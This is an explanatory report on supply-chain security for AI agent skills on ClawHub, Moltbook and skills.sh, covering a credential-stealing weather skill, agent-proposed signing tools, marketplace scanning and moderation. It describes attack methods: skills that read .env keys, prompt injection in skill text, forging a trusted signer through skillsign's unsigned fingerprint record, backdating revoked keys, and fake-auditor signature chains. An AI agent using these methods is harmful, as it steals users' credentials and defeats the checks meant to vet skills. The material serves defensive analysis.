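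In Claude Code, the tool list in a skill's frontmatter could even help a thief. According to *lesson 03 allowed tools*, an unofficial tutorial, the skill's publisher writes the list, and the listed tools run without a permission prompt. Anthropic's documentation also describes a setting for whether the user or the model can start a skill, but this controls when the skill runs, not what it can reach.

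Anyone who installs skills from strangers in OpenClaw or Claude Code should turn isolation on and check which folders the sandbox can read. Developers often keep the .env file in the project folder, so a sandbox that lets a skill read the whole project also lets it read the keys in that file.

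## The verification tools agents proposed and published after the theft

The fake weather skill prompted agents on Moltbook to discuss how they could check skills themselves. On 30 January 2026, an account named eudaemon_0 published a post titled "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". In it, eudaemon_0 reported Rufio's scan and asked for four safeguards. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* preserves the post's text but replaces the author's name with a code. BornAgainBeardy (2026), also an agent, names the author as eudaemon_0 in *Moltbook Weekly*, an article it wrote because its user asked for regular coverage of Moltbook.

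A skill file is plain text, while a binary is a compiled program that people can't easily read, so the comparison isn't literal. But an agent acts on a skill file much as a computer runs a program, with no evidence of who wrote the file.

The post asked for:

1. **Signed skills**, with Moltbook verifying each author's identity.
2. **Isnad chains**, which list who wrote a skill, who audited it and who vouches for it.
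3. **Permission manifests**, in which a skill declares what it needs to access.
4. **Community audits**, in which agents run YARA scans and publish the results.

According to the post, a scan of the fourth kind caught the weather skill. The skill's publisher could have signed it and written a manifest that declared few permissions.

The first request depended on Moltbook's own security, which failed within days. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, with about 1.5 million agents' API keys in it. Reporters at 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. An attacker could therefore have published a skill under a trusted author's "verified" name. The tools that followed avoid this problem by using keys that authors keep on their own machines.

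An isnad is the list of people who passed on a hadith, a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Hadith scholars studied each narrator's honesty and memory, and asked whether each one could have met the next. A chain of signatures on a skill supplies only the names, so someone still has to find out whether the signers are reliable.

eudaemon_0 may have picked up the idea from another agent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), the account had already adopted Islamic ideas about sincerity, apparently from AI-Noon, an agent that reminds its user of prayer times and comments on Moltbook in the manner of a Muslim jurist.

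### Four positions in the replies

By about 10 February the post had 4,016 upvotes and more than 106,000 comments, a total that BornAgainBeardy found suspicious. Neither number is a good measure of how many agents considered the proposals. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* classed 47.9% of all Moltbook comments as formulaic, a category that includes generic praise and spam. Upvotes were also easy to forge. Astral Codex Ten describes an account that declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site. BornAgainBeardy found four positions among the replies but names only a few supporters of each.

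One group wanted to record agents' identities and histories on a blockchain, using a standard called ERC-8004. An agent named Claudy_AI argued that 847 successful transactions over six months without a dispute were better evidence than the word of three other agents. Six months of history was hypothetical, since OpenClaw was only about two months old. Such a history takes time to build, and its owner can't delete the unfavorable parts. But an attacker can create a clean history by trading with their own accounts, and a seller's past transactions reveal little about the code in the next version of a skill.

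*Skillsets on the Chain*, an academic paper from August 2026, proposes recording evidence about the skill as well as its publisher. An agent submits a skill in a signed transaction, and a verifying agent checks whether the skill's behaviour is consistent. If the skill passes, a program on the blockchain gives it a trust score between 0 and 1 and updates the submitting agent's score. The blockchain protects the recorded verdict from later changes, even if the verdict is mistaken.

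Another group preferred a web of trust. Users would start by trusting a few auditors, such as eudaemon_0, Rufio and an agent named Mark_Crystal, and reputation would spread from them. This needs no blockchain and could begin immediately. Curating skills may also improve agents' performance. Metere cites research in which curated skill libraries raised agents' benchmark scores, while adding self-generated skills indiscriminately could lower them.

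A few auditors would struggle to keep up, however. At ten minutes per skill, three auditors would each have needed about 159 hours to read the 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February once, and every update would have added to the work.

A more serious objection is that a trusted person may be dishonest. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) gives the example of XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent roughly two years making plausible contributions, gained permission to change the code, and put a backdoor into two releases in 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered it while investigating slow remote logins. Signing would not have exposed the backdoor, because Jia Tan was a trusted publisher with a valid key. The paper proposes that several people sign each release. It claims only that the attacker would have had to do more,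 not that this would have prevented the attack.

Moltbook's official account was among those who wanted to start with permission manifests. If a text formatter requests access to environment variables, anyone can see something is wrong without knowing who published the tool. The main objection is that a manifest protects nobody unless the host program enforces it.

BornAgainBeardy also favoured manifests, as long as the agent's software enforced them, and thought the blockchain proposals were premature. The article called on Rufio to publish the YARA rules, which would have let other agents repeat the scan and provided some of the missing evidence that it took place.

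Finally, an agent named bicep suggested prediction markets, in which agents that had read a skill's code would bet on whether it was malicious. The price would give users a probability, which is more informative than a label of "safe" or "unsafe". The chance of a profit would also give agents a reason to read obscure skills.

But someone has to decide who won each bet, so the market still needs a trusted auditor. The market could also reward an attack, because a publisher could bet that their own skill was malicious and then release a malicious update. Most skills might have no market at all, since most ClawHub listings don't attract even a star or a comment.

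### An author, an auditor and a stranger use skillsign

A signing tool called skillsign appeared on ClawHub at 03:52 UTC on 31 January, no more than 28 hours after the post. It is a single Python file with one dependency. Its ClawHub listing, *Skillsign*, uses the word "isnād", which suggests the publisher had seen the discussion.

Suppose the developer of a genuine weather skill uses skillsign to create a private and a public key. When the developer signs the skill's folder, the tool saves a signed manifest of file hashes in a subfolder. An auditor then reads the skill and signs the same files with another key. A user gets both public keys from reliable sources and adds them to the tool's trust list on their own machine.

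Later, a stranger changes the forecast script so that it reads the user's .env file. The stranger then signs the altered folder. According to the tool's documentation, the user should see these results:

| Event | Result of the check | Signers in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The author signs the folder | Files intact, signer trusted | Author |
| The auditor signs the same files | Files intact, signer trusted | Author, auditor |
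| The stranger alters the script | Tampered, script modified | Author, auditor |
| The stranger signs the altered folder | Files intact, signer untrusted | Author, auditor, stranger |

In the last row, "intact" means only that nothing has changed since the stranger signed. The word "untrusted" is the user's only warning. The chain also shows two trusted signers, but they vouched for the old script. The sample chain in the documentation also has a trusted signer followed by an untrusted one, without guidance on what to do about it. A cautious user should reject the folder unless the most recent signer is trusted.

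Even a trusted signature doesn't show what the signer checked. The documentation describes everyone in the chain as an author, so an auditor who read every line looks the same as one who signed without reading. It also doesn't describe a way to require that both an author and an auditor approve the current files.

ClawHub's automated review found a flaw in skillsign that could remove the one warning in the last row. The tool identifies a signer by a fingerprint, a short value computed from the public key. To check whether the signer is trusted, it reads the fingerprint from a record in the signature subfolder, but the signature doesn't cover that record. A stranger could sign with their own key and put the author's fingerprint in the record, and the tool could then report the signature as trusted.

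To fix this, ClawHub recommends that the tool compute the fingerprint from the key that verified the signature and reject the folder if the record doesn't match. ClawHub's reviewer read the code without running it, and Koc and colleagues treat the accuracy of the marketplace's scanners as unknown. But the finding is specific enough that anyone who can read Python can check it.

The publisher added a way to revoke keys 38 minutes after the first release. The tool considers the time of signing when it checks for revocation, but it reads that time from the same unprotected record. A thief with a revoked key might therefore be able to backdate a new signature.

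Revocation is also local, as ClawHub noted in April, so when an author announces that a key has been stolen, each user has to revoke it on their own machine. The private key is stored unencrypted in a file in the author's home directory. ClawHub's record from late May still lists the 31 January version as the latest, so the publisher had apparently not released a fix there.

### Signed posts

Moltbook identifies an agent by its API key, so anyone who steals the key can post as that agent. ClawHub's *Moltbook Signed Posts* describes a skill that lets an agent sign its posts with a separate private key. Its example is timestamped 4 February, the day after Moltbook reopened following the database breach.

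The agent joins the current time *t* to the text of the post *m* and signs them together:

*s* = Sign(private key, *t* : *m*).

The agent then adds the time, the signature and its public key to the end of the post. A reader can use these to check that neither the text nor the time has changed. The reader also has to confirm that the public key belongs to the agent, so the instructions recommend publishing the key in the agent's Moltbook profile and on Twitter. The copy on Twitter matters because someone who has taken over the Moltbook account could probably change the profile.

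ClawHub's audit found that the instructions go too far in claiming that the timestamp prevents replay, in which someone reuses an old signed message. The verification steps don't check whether a post is recent or has appeared before, so a copy of an old post will still pass.

Suppose an auditor signs a post in February stating that a weather skill is safe, and the publisher adds malicious code in March. The publisher could repost the auditor's statement, and the signature would still be valid. Readers could check the date, and the auditor could include the hash of the version they examined. The hash is the better safeguard because a malicious update could appear an hour after the audit.

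Moltbook had no built-in support for signed posts, so each reader had to check signatures by hand. An unsigned post would also have aroused little suspicion while most agents didn't sign theirs. The skill's instructions describe it as a grassroots effort to persuade the platform to adopt proper identity checks.

### Protocol Zero's manifest

A project called Protocol Zero published a short proposal, *Skill Isnad Chain*, which puts an isnad chain and a permission manifest in one file. Its example covers version 1.2.0 of a skill called weather-check. The chain lists weather-labs as the author and Protocol Zero itself as the auditor. The only permission in the manifest is access to the US National Weather Service's data server.

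This format improves on skillsign's chain by recording whether each signer is an author or an auditor. If the host program enforced the single network permission, the skill would also have trouble sending stolen keys to an unrelated server.

However, the file only outlines a format. The signatures are placeholders, and the proposal doesn't specify what they should cover. The example also contains no file hashes. If the signatures covered only the text of this manifest, an attacker could replace the skill's script without changing the listed author, auditor or permissions. The example also leaves out the promised list of other packages the skill depends on.

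An implementation would need to add the hash of the complete folder and have both the author and the auditor sign it. It would also need to tell users where to get each signer's public key, because an ID such as "protocol-zero" is only a name.

### Invented auditors

An attacker who can create fake auditors doesn't have to deceive a real one. Suppose an attacker registers one account as a publisher and ten more as auditors, each with its own key, and uses them all to sign the same malicious skill. That skill now has eleven valid signatures, while a genuine skill signed by its publisher and one auditor has two. Users who judge skills by the length of the signature chain will choose the malicious one.

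Creating accounts on this scale was easy on Moltbook. Li reports that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that nothing limited how fast someone could post. Among 22,020 agents in the early data, 6,823 (31%) belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name. The largest group, coalition_node, had 167 agents. A shared name doesn't prove that one person owned all the accounts, or that the owner meant any harm.

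But coordinated accounts were already active. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the initial dataset. When more than one of them commented on a post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A script that can produce tens of thousands of comments could just as easily produce endorsements of a skill.

skillsign's trust list offers some protection. Ten unknown auditors remain untrusted, however many times they sign, because the user has to add each trusted key. But this gives an honest new auditor no way to earn trust within the tool, and users have to learn elsewhere which auditors are competent.

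Letting auditors vouch for one another would solve that problem, but if one trusted auditor carelessly vouches for a fake, the fake can vouch for all the other fakes. A verifier could reduce the damage by counting everyone introduced by the same auditor as a single vote. The proposal to require several signers has a similar weakness, since it works only if different people control the keys.

Charging for each identity, as some blockchain systems do, would make fake auditors more expensive. But unpaid auditors may not want to pay the fee, and an attacker who expects to empty a cryptocurrency wallet may be willing to pay it ten times.

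### Getting the verifier from the marketplace

Users can get skillsign from ClawHub, the marketplace whose skills it is meant to check. Someone who controlled ClawHub or the publisher's account could replace skillsign with a copy that approves everything. Running the altered copy on its own folder wouldn't reveal the change, because it would approve that folder too.

By mid-February, Koi had found malicious skills on ClawHub that posed as security scanners. A user worried about stolen credentials could have installed one while looking for protection.

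ClawHub's verdicts on the real signing tools were inconsistent. Its April page for skillsign rated the skill benign with medium confidence, but a page from May labeled it suspicious and recommended a review. Some caution is reasonable, because a signing tool reads every file in a folder and stores a sensitive key, and skillsign also had a flaw in its trust check. But a user can't tell from the word "suspicious" whether the tool is malicious or has a bug.

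A similar tool, Signet, also received mixed results on its March listing, ClawHub's *Openclaw Signet*, where VirusTotal rated it suspicious and OpenClaw rated it benign. Signet records the hashes of the skills a user has installed and reports later changes, but it doesn't establish who published them. According to ClawHub's review, if a skill is already malicious when Signet first records it, the tool will treat the malicious version as correct.

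A user can avoid relying on ClawHub by getting the verifier and its author's key elsewhere and reading the code before running it. This is practical with skillsign because the program is one file. ClawHub recommends trying skillsign in an isolated environment first and checking other authors' keys through a separate channel.

### How many people use the tools

Few people seem to have kept these tools installed. The table compares ClawHub's figures for the three tools with those for Steinberger's ordinary weather skill.

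| Skill | Downloads | Current installs | Downloads per current install |
|---|---|---|---|
| skillsign, April | About 1,900 | 3 | About 630 |
| Moltbook Signed Posts, April | About 1,600 | 2 | About 800 |
| Signet, March | About 1,200 | 3 | About 400 |
| Steinberger's Weather, undated | About 129,000 | 3,400 | About 38 |

All three tools have over a thousand downloads and almost no current installs. Many of the downloads could come from programs that copy or scan the whole marketplace. The numbers are rough, but they give no sign of wide use.

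skillsign's later figures are harder to interpret. In late May, ClawHub recorded 2,504 downloads, 94 installs over the tool's lifetime and still only 3 current ones. The April page had shown a lifetime total of 3. Either about 90 people installed and removed the tool in between, or ClawHub changed how it counts installs.

Low use matters more for a signing tool than for a weather skill, which works even if nobody else has it. A signing tool is useful only if the publisher signs, the user checks the signature, and both use the same format. Since skillsign, Signed Posts and Protocol Zero's manifest all use different formats, a user who adopted one couldn't use it to check the others' signatures.

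### Who wrote the post and the tools

An agent's account doesn't show who decided what to post, so the posts alone can't confirm that agents organised their own defence, as people have described. Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from those under human direction by measuring how regularly they posted. The method relies on OpenClaw's heartbeat, which wakes an agent at set intervals (at least four hours apart for Moltbook). A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should make its posts less regular.

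Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean:

CoV = *σ* / *μ*.

An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a mean interval of 4 hours, a standard deviation of about 0.7 hours and a CoV of about 0.18. An agent that posts at intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same mean but a CoV of about 1.44. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced.

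The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% scored in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced range and 29.9% in between.

Li also looked for the first accounts to post on six themes that had attracted outside attention, including consciousness, hostility to humans and a lobster-themed religion. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. Li judged that four probably originated with humans, attributed one to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions and found mixed evidence on the sixth.

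Li tested the method using the shutdown that followed the database breach. Owners had to log their agents back in when the site reopened. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits with irregular accounts having attentive owners, but those owners might have logged their agents back in sooner without having written the agents' posts.

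The paper also contains errors that weaken this test. It gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in its methods section are almost 68 hours apart. It reports in one place that human-directed agents returned first, and in another that agents on a regular schedule did. Li acknowledges that the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain mistakes.

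The study has little direct bearing on eudaemon_0. The security post isn't among the six themes, and Li doesn't report a score for the account. The overall share of irregular accounts doesn't show who controlled a particular one. Even a score for eudaemon_0 would measure only the timing of its posts, which doesn't establish who wrote them. A person can schedule their own words at regular intervals, and an agent can write a whole post after an unscheduled one-line request.

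eudaemon_0 also campaigned for agents to use an encrypted messaging app, and Astral Codex Ten found that the account's human owner had created the app. Its article attributes the campaign mainly to the agent's loyalty to its owner, perhaps with some direct human control, and notes that every project its author had seen on Moltbook appeared to involve a person. The owner therefore had an interest in tools for agents, but this doesn't show who wrote the security post.

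Classifying each post as the work of either a human or an independent agent may also be too simple. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* concludes from an inspection of OpenClaw's software that an agent's output depends mainly on its identity file, its instructions and the other text in its context window. A person may write some of that text and never see the resulting post.

It is also unclear who wrote the published tools. An account called FELMONON published skillsign, but the listing doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The signed-posts skill credits LumiNova, which describes itself as the first agent to sign Moltbook posts, but nothing on the page shows who wrote the scripts. Protocol Zero's file names no individual author. All three may be the work of agents, people or both, so the evidence doesn't support calling any of them agent-built.

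### Later work by agents

The best-documented case of an agent helping to check skills is the audit that found the ClawHavoc campaign. According to Koi's report, which is written in the voice of Oren Yomtov's OpenClaw agent, Alex, the audit began when Alex asked what was in the skills it was installing. Koi has an interest in telling the story this way because the report also promotes a product, but the report names the person responsible and lists the malicious skills.

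That product, Clawdex, is a skill that checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones, before or after installation. It comes close to the community audit that eudaemon_0 had requested, although a company controls the list. A match is a strong reason to avoid a skill, but a new malicious skill may not be on the list yet. Koi doesn't say whether Alex wrote any of Clawdex's code.

An agent also claims to have built a signing tool for its own memory. *From Hash Chains to Signed Chains* (2026), a post from 23 February, describes three versions made between 2:49 and 5:50 that morning. The first, about 150 lines long, recorded hashes of the agent's memory files in a linked log. The second did this automatically on each heartbeat. The third signed every entry, and its first entry covered 21 files. The post connects the project with eudaemon_0's argument for signed skills. It is the agent's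 own account and doesn't describe what part the agent's owner played.

A log like this can show when a memory file changed and which key signed the change. This would help an owner investigate a malicious skill that had planted an instruction in the agent's memory. The log wouldn't necessarily prevent the change, because the agent might record the planted instruction and sign it like any other entry.

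The post also identifies a weakness in the third version, which loads the private key into the signing process, where malicious code could copy it. The author had found an ERC-8004 skill on ClawHub that keeps the key in a separate process, so the agent can only request signatures, much as a credential proxy does with API keys.

Other proposals came from a February hackathon run by Circle, the company behind the digital currency USDC. On 7 February an agent account presented an escrow system that would hold payments until a seller delivered, with spending limits to stop a prompt injection from emptying a wallet. Such limits could reduce losses from a skill like bob-p2p-beta, which told agents to buy a worthless token. BornAgainBeardy also listed ClawShield, a security tool for OpenClaw agents, but left open which of the hackathon's projects would turn out to be real.

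By mid-2026, ClawHub was also using an agent to check skills. According to OpenClaw, the marketplace's automated checks include an OpenAI Codex agent, which receives the three scanners' results for each new version of a skill. The agent reviews far more skills than the volunteers on Moltbook could have read. It also leaves most users dependent on one company's reviewer, whereas eudaemon_0 had wanted many agents to publish their own results.

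## How marketplaces admit, remove and recall skills

Few people kept the verification tools that agents built installed, so most users still depend on the marketplace. Its operators decide who may publish, what to check before listing a skill, what to tell users and how to respond to reports. ClawHub changed its rules on all four in 2026.

### From an account-age rule to held releases

Under ClawHub's early rules, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. An undated user guide on ClawHub quotes an error message with a 14-day minimum, so the rule has apparently changed. A minimum account age delays an attacker who needs a new account after a ban, but it doesn't limit what an older account can upload. One account published over 300 of the ClawHavoc skills.

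ClawHub also let signed-in users report skills, and it hid any skill that more than three people had reported. A moderator no longer had to act before a skill was hidden, but someone with four fake accounts could have hidden a competitor's legitimate skill.

OpenClaw announced automated scanning on 7 February 2026, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. As OpenClaw described it, ClawHub packed each skill into an archive and looked up its hash in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal had no analysis, ClawHub uploaded the archive, and Google's Gemini model read the skill and summarised what it did. The archive included publisher details, so the hash lookup alone wouldn't have matched the same skill republished from another account.

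ClawHub approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that the scan was "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in ordinary language don't match a virus signature. OpenClaw appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, who had built the demonstration attack on ClawdHub, as lead security adviser.

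OpenClaw's own reviewer began as a Codex agent prompted to look for risks specific to agents. On 3 June, Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* that ClawHub had added SkillSpector and a Skill Card for every skill. The card lists the skill's publisher, capabilities, origin and review findings. ClawHub verifies these details instead of relying on the publisher's description. By mid-July OpenClaw had also released its review system as an open-source tool, *ClawScan* (2026), which lets anyone run several scanners on a skill and have a model weigh the results.

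It is less clear when ClawHub began to hold skills back until the checks finished. OpenClaw wrote in its June announcement that every skill passed the checks before publication, but in that month's documentation it wrote only that new releases "may" stay out of normal installation and download pages until the checks finished. At the end of May, 1,580 of the 67,453 public skills that Koc and colleagues examined had no VirusTotal result.

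OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes the current rules, which are stricter. ClawHub stores each release as pending, and users can't find, install or download it until automated checks on those exact files have passed. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish the release, so an attacker can't get a skill published by making a scanner crash. A scanner that skips a large file and reports no problem could still let a skill like omnicogg through.

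Updates go through the same process as new skills, so even a publisher with a good reputation can't replace a skill's files without another check. The check still doesn't cover a web page that changes later.

### Who may publish under a name

ClawHub checks that a publisher's login token is valid for the account they want to publish under. If a plugin's package name includes an owner's name, that name must match the account, so only someone with access to the openclaw account can publish a plugin whose name starts with @openclaw. A company whose name has been claimed by someone else can ask ClawHub's staff to review the case.

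Publishers also can't give a skill topics such as "official", "verified", "audited" or "trusted". This rule applies only to topics, but Saha and colleagues found that agents respond to claims of trustworthiness in a skill's description.

Someone who steals a publisher's token could pass the account check. Plugin publishers can reduce this risk with trusted publishing, in which ClawHub accepts releases from one named GitHub repository and workflow, and GitHub confirms where each release came from. The publisher then doesn't need to store a long-lived token in the repository. But the first release and releases triggered by a version tag still need one, and ClawHub's workflow for publishing skills also uses a stored token. Trusted publishing also doesn't stop someone who can change the approved workflow from publishing.

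### What ClawHub shows users

Earlier in 2026, ClawHub's listings showed verdicts from VirusTotal and OpenClaw, with a banner on skills that ClawHub considered suspicious. The *nvidia-nemoclaw* skill had the banner, and both verdicts were "suspicious". According to OpenClaw's review, the skill needed an NVIDIA API key but its marketplace record listed no credentials. Users had to decide whether the omission was an oversight or an attempt to hide something.

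OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the current system, which gives each skill a risk level and a separate audit status. The risk level is low, medium or high, depending mainly on how much the skill could affect. The audit status gives advice about the skill and is usually Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A skill that publishes posts might get a medium risk level and a Review status because it does what it claims but acts through the user's account.

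"Pass" means that ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings, so a skill can pass even if a scanner found something.

ClawHub's reviewer takes its list of risks from the Agentic Skills Top 10 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The risks include prompt injection, exposed credentials, unsafe execution and poisoned memory. The reviewer checks whether a skill discloses its abilities and needs them for its stated purpose. OWASP doesn't assess the skills itself. Koc and colleagues also group their findings by these categories, and they note that their labels aren't official OWASP ones.

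### skills.sh, NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI

Skills on Vercel's skills.sh stay on GitHub, so Vercel has no uploaded releases to hold back. Instead, it shows users the results of outside audits on each skill's page and in the command-line installer. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, Gen, Socket and Snyk were auditing more than 60,000 skills. Corrons (2026) announced the security company Gen's part in the audits on 17 February in *The trust layer for the agentic era*.

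Vercel hides malicious skills from search results and the leaderboard. Someone with a direct link sees a warning before installing, a weaker measure than ClawHub's block. An audit can also go out of date if the skill changes later, as the Paperclip clones did.

NVIDIA has an easier task because it verifies skills from its own product teams, not from strangers. Its release process starts with a SkillSpector scan of the skill's whole folder. The team fixes or explains serious findings, then completes a skill card that records the owner, licence, intended use, risks and other details. Finally, NVIDIA signs the skill, and the user or an automated system should check the signature before installing it.

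NVIDIA also tests verified skills by having an agent attempt the same tasks with and without the skill. A published report gives the change in correctness, security, discoverability, effectiveness and efficiency. Users can see whether the skill improved the agent's work, which a scan alone doesn't measure.

Anthropic runs a basic automated review of every plugin submitted to its directory. Plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge have had a further review of quality and safety, but Anthropic warns that its checks have limits. Its directory policy also provides for continuing reviews after listing.

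To submit a plugin, a publisher connects a GitHub account, and Anthropic's portal checks that the account can change the plugin's repository. This check stops a stranger from submitting someone else's plugin, but it doesn't stop someone who has taken over a maintainer's account. The repository can be private during submission but must be public before the listing appears.

OpenAI used both automated and human checks to review plugins for its original ChatGPT plugin store, according to Li and colleagues. It shut the store down on 9 April 2024, after few developers and users had adopted it. The store's reviewers had a simpler job than reviewers of plugins for today's coding agents, which may run code on the user's machine. Codex now has its own marketplace, where NVIDIA plans to offer its skills.

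### When auditors disagree

ClawHub's three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that at least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but in 81.9% of those cases only one did. All three flagged just 468. The table shows how often each scanner flagged skills, grouped by ClawHub's final verdict.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
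|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Because the scanners look for different things, a marketplace that relied only on SkillSpector would have missed most of the skills ClawHub judged malicious and flagged a third of the clean ones. But the final verdicts aren't an independent test of the scanners, because ClawHub's model based them partly on the scanners' results. The model also used information about the publisher, the skill's origin and past moderation, which could explain why it judged 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged.

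Two cases show why a vote among scanners would work badly. A skill called granola copies meeting notes to the user's computer with the user's own login token. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub rated it clean because it openly explains what it does. A Roku controller from a known OpenClaw maintainer was rated suspicious. It allowed control of the device through Telegram and a local channel without clearly disclosing either one or limiting who could use them.

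ClawHub judged another skill, browse, malicious because it promoted ways to get past websites' bot defences, though it may not harm the person who installs it. ClawHub's "malicious" label can therefore apply to a tool that enables abuse without stealing from its user.

Reviewers disagreed more sharply about Agent Tinman. ClawHub marked it suspicious, pending human review, because VirusTotal detected malware in it and it contained phrases typical of prompt injection. Snyk, in an article about skill scanners, called it a legitimate community effort. The warning may have been a false alarm, like those SkillSpector raised about security tools in Workloft's trial.

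On skills.sh, several repositories have a skill called find-skills, which helps an agent find and install other skills. In March, Snyk's *find-skills* (2026) failed one copy as a critical risk, partly because Snyk considered skills.sh itself an unverified site. Nine days later, Snyk gave a copy in another repository only a medium-risk warning. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *find-skills* (2026) passed a third copy, which downloads skills and checks them with Snyk's scanner. The files may differ, so these audits don't prove that the companies disagree about identical code. In all three audits, the skill fetches outside code, and users have to decide whether that is acceptable in an installer.

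On 20 February, Socket and Snyk both failed a skill called moltbook, which contained an instruction for Mac users to run a disguised command that would download and run a remote script. That instruction is much stronger evidence of malice than a general ability to install software. When audits conflict, the auditors' stated reasons are more useful to a user than the number of passes and failures.

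### Certifying that a skill helps

A safe skill may still be useless. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, cite a benchmark in which 92 of 98 software engineering skills had no significant effect. In another benchmark, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In November 2026, they proposed a stricter form of NVIDIA's comparison for marketplaces that test many skills and let publishers try again.

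To test a skill, an agent attempts each task with and without it, under the same conditions. The marketplace first records the skill's hash in a public log, and the examiner then commits to a secret number. That secret and a public random number generated later determine the tasks. This keeps the author from tailoring the skill to the tasks and the examiner from choosing tasks that suit it. After the exam, the examiner reveals the secret so that anyone can check the tasks and recompute the decision. An examiner who leaked the secret early could still help an author cheat.

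The decision works like a series of bets that the skill helps. Suppose each task has a simple pass or fail result. Let *Dᵢ* be 1 if the agent passes task *i* only with the skill, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if the skill makes no difference. In a basic version of the test, the score after *n* tasks is

*Kₙ* = (1 + *D*₁/4)(1 + *D*₂/4) … (1 + *Dₙ*/4).

The score starts at 1, and the marketplace admits the skill if it reaches 20. A skill that doesn't help has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the exam runs, so the examiner can stop as soon as the score reaches 20. Each success multiplies the score by 1.25, so a skill that made the difference on every task would need 14 tasks. If it caused two failures along the way, it would need 17 successes. The full method adjusts the size of the bets as results come in.

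This kind of early stopping makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. In simulations, repeating a t-test after every task admitted useless skills between 20.0% and 34.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Resubmission causes a similar problem. In 42.4% of simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times got through a gate that judged each exam separately. When all versions of the skill shared one allowance for error, the rate fell to 2.4%. The full method also limits the expected share of useless skills among those a marketplace admits.

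This protection requires more evidence than current benchmarks provide. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that the median helpful skill in one benchmark would need 56 tasks, or 135 if false admissions are also limited across the marketplace. The benchmark has only 18 paired results per skill.

They also tested the gate with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for under $10 per study. On tasks they designed, the gate admitted both skills they wrote to help and all three published skills they tried. It refused skills with wrong instructions and one that contained answers to public examples. It also admitted a placebo that happened to raise the pass rate, because the gate measures only whether a skill helps, not why. On mathematics tasks from Google DeepMind, it refused all five skills.

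Certifying that a skill is useful doesn't show that it is safe. The credential-stealing weather skill returned a real forecast, so it could have passed a test that checked only the answer. A mathematics skill that failed such a test could be harmless. Usefulness and safety tests also need different pass rules. A skill that helps with 99 tasks and fails on one may be worth using, but a skill that steals a key once in 100 tasks should be rejected. A marketplace could save money by running both tests at once, with decoy credentials in the sandbox, as long as a single theft overrides the average score.

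### Reports, removals and appeals

Signed-in ClawHub users can report a listed skill for malicious content, impersonation, suspicious installation steps or undeclared permissions. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells users to report ordinary security flaws to the publisher, because ClawHub doesn't repair other people's code. A skill that prints a login token by mistake may therefore stay listed until its publisher fixes it.

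In serious cases, moderators can hide a listing or place its publisher on hold, so later releases may start out hidden. They can also withdraw a single version. According to a copy of OpenClaw's staff guide hosted by Tessl, ClawHub then marks a safe remaining version as the latest, or keeps the skill hidden if there is none. Banning a publisher hides all their skills and cancels their login tokens. If staff lift the ban, the hidden skills return but the old tokens remain invalid.

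Publishers can appeal or, as OpenClaw explains, request a new scan. They can also download the scan results for a blocked version, fix the problem and submit a new version. This helps honest publishers clear false alarms, but the scan results also show attackers what the scanner detected.

### Why delisting is not recall

All of these removals change ClawHub's records, so they stop new installations from the marketplace but don't delete the skill from computers that already have it. OpenClaw's start-up filter checks whether an installed skill can run but not whether ClawHub has withdrawn it, so the agent may keep using a withdrawn skill.

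Snyk cites SkillGuard, a supposed security scanner that shares its name with Pan and colleagues' permission system. ClawHub removed it, but Snyk says this came too late for the hundreds of users who had already installed it. Rotifer, which promotes its own scanner, reported that ClawHub's most downloaded skill had 311,000 downloads when the marketplace delisted it. Rotifer counts each download as an installation, which probably overstates the number of users. A delisting doesn't prove that a skill was malicious.

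Other copies may survive on mirrors and in forks. Koc and colleagues cite research that found malicious PyPI packages still available from mirrors after their discovery. Skills are even easier to copy because most are short text files. The licence shown on ClawHub's listing for Moltbook Signed Posts lets anyone modify and redistribute the skill without crediting its author. Searching for the original publisher's name may therefore miss copies of a skill under such a licence.

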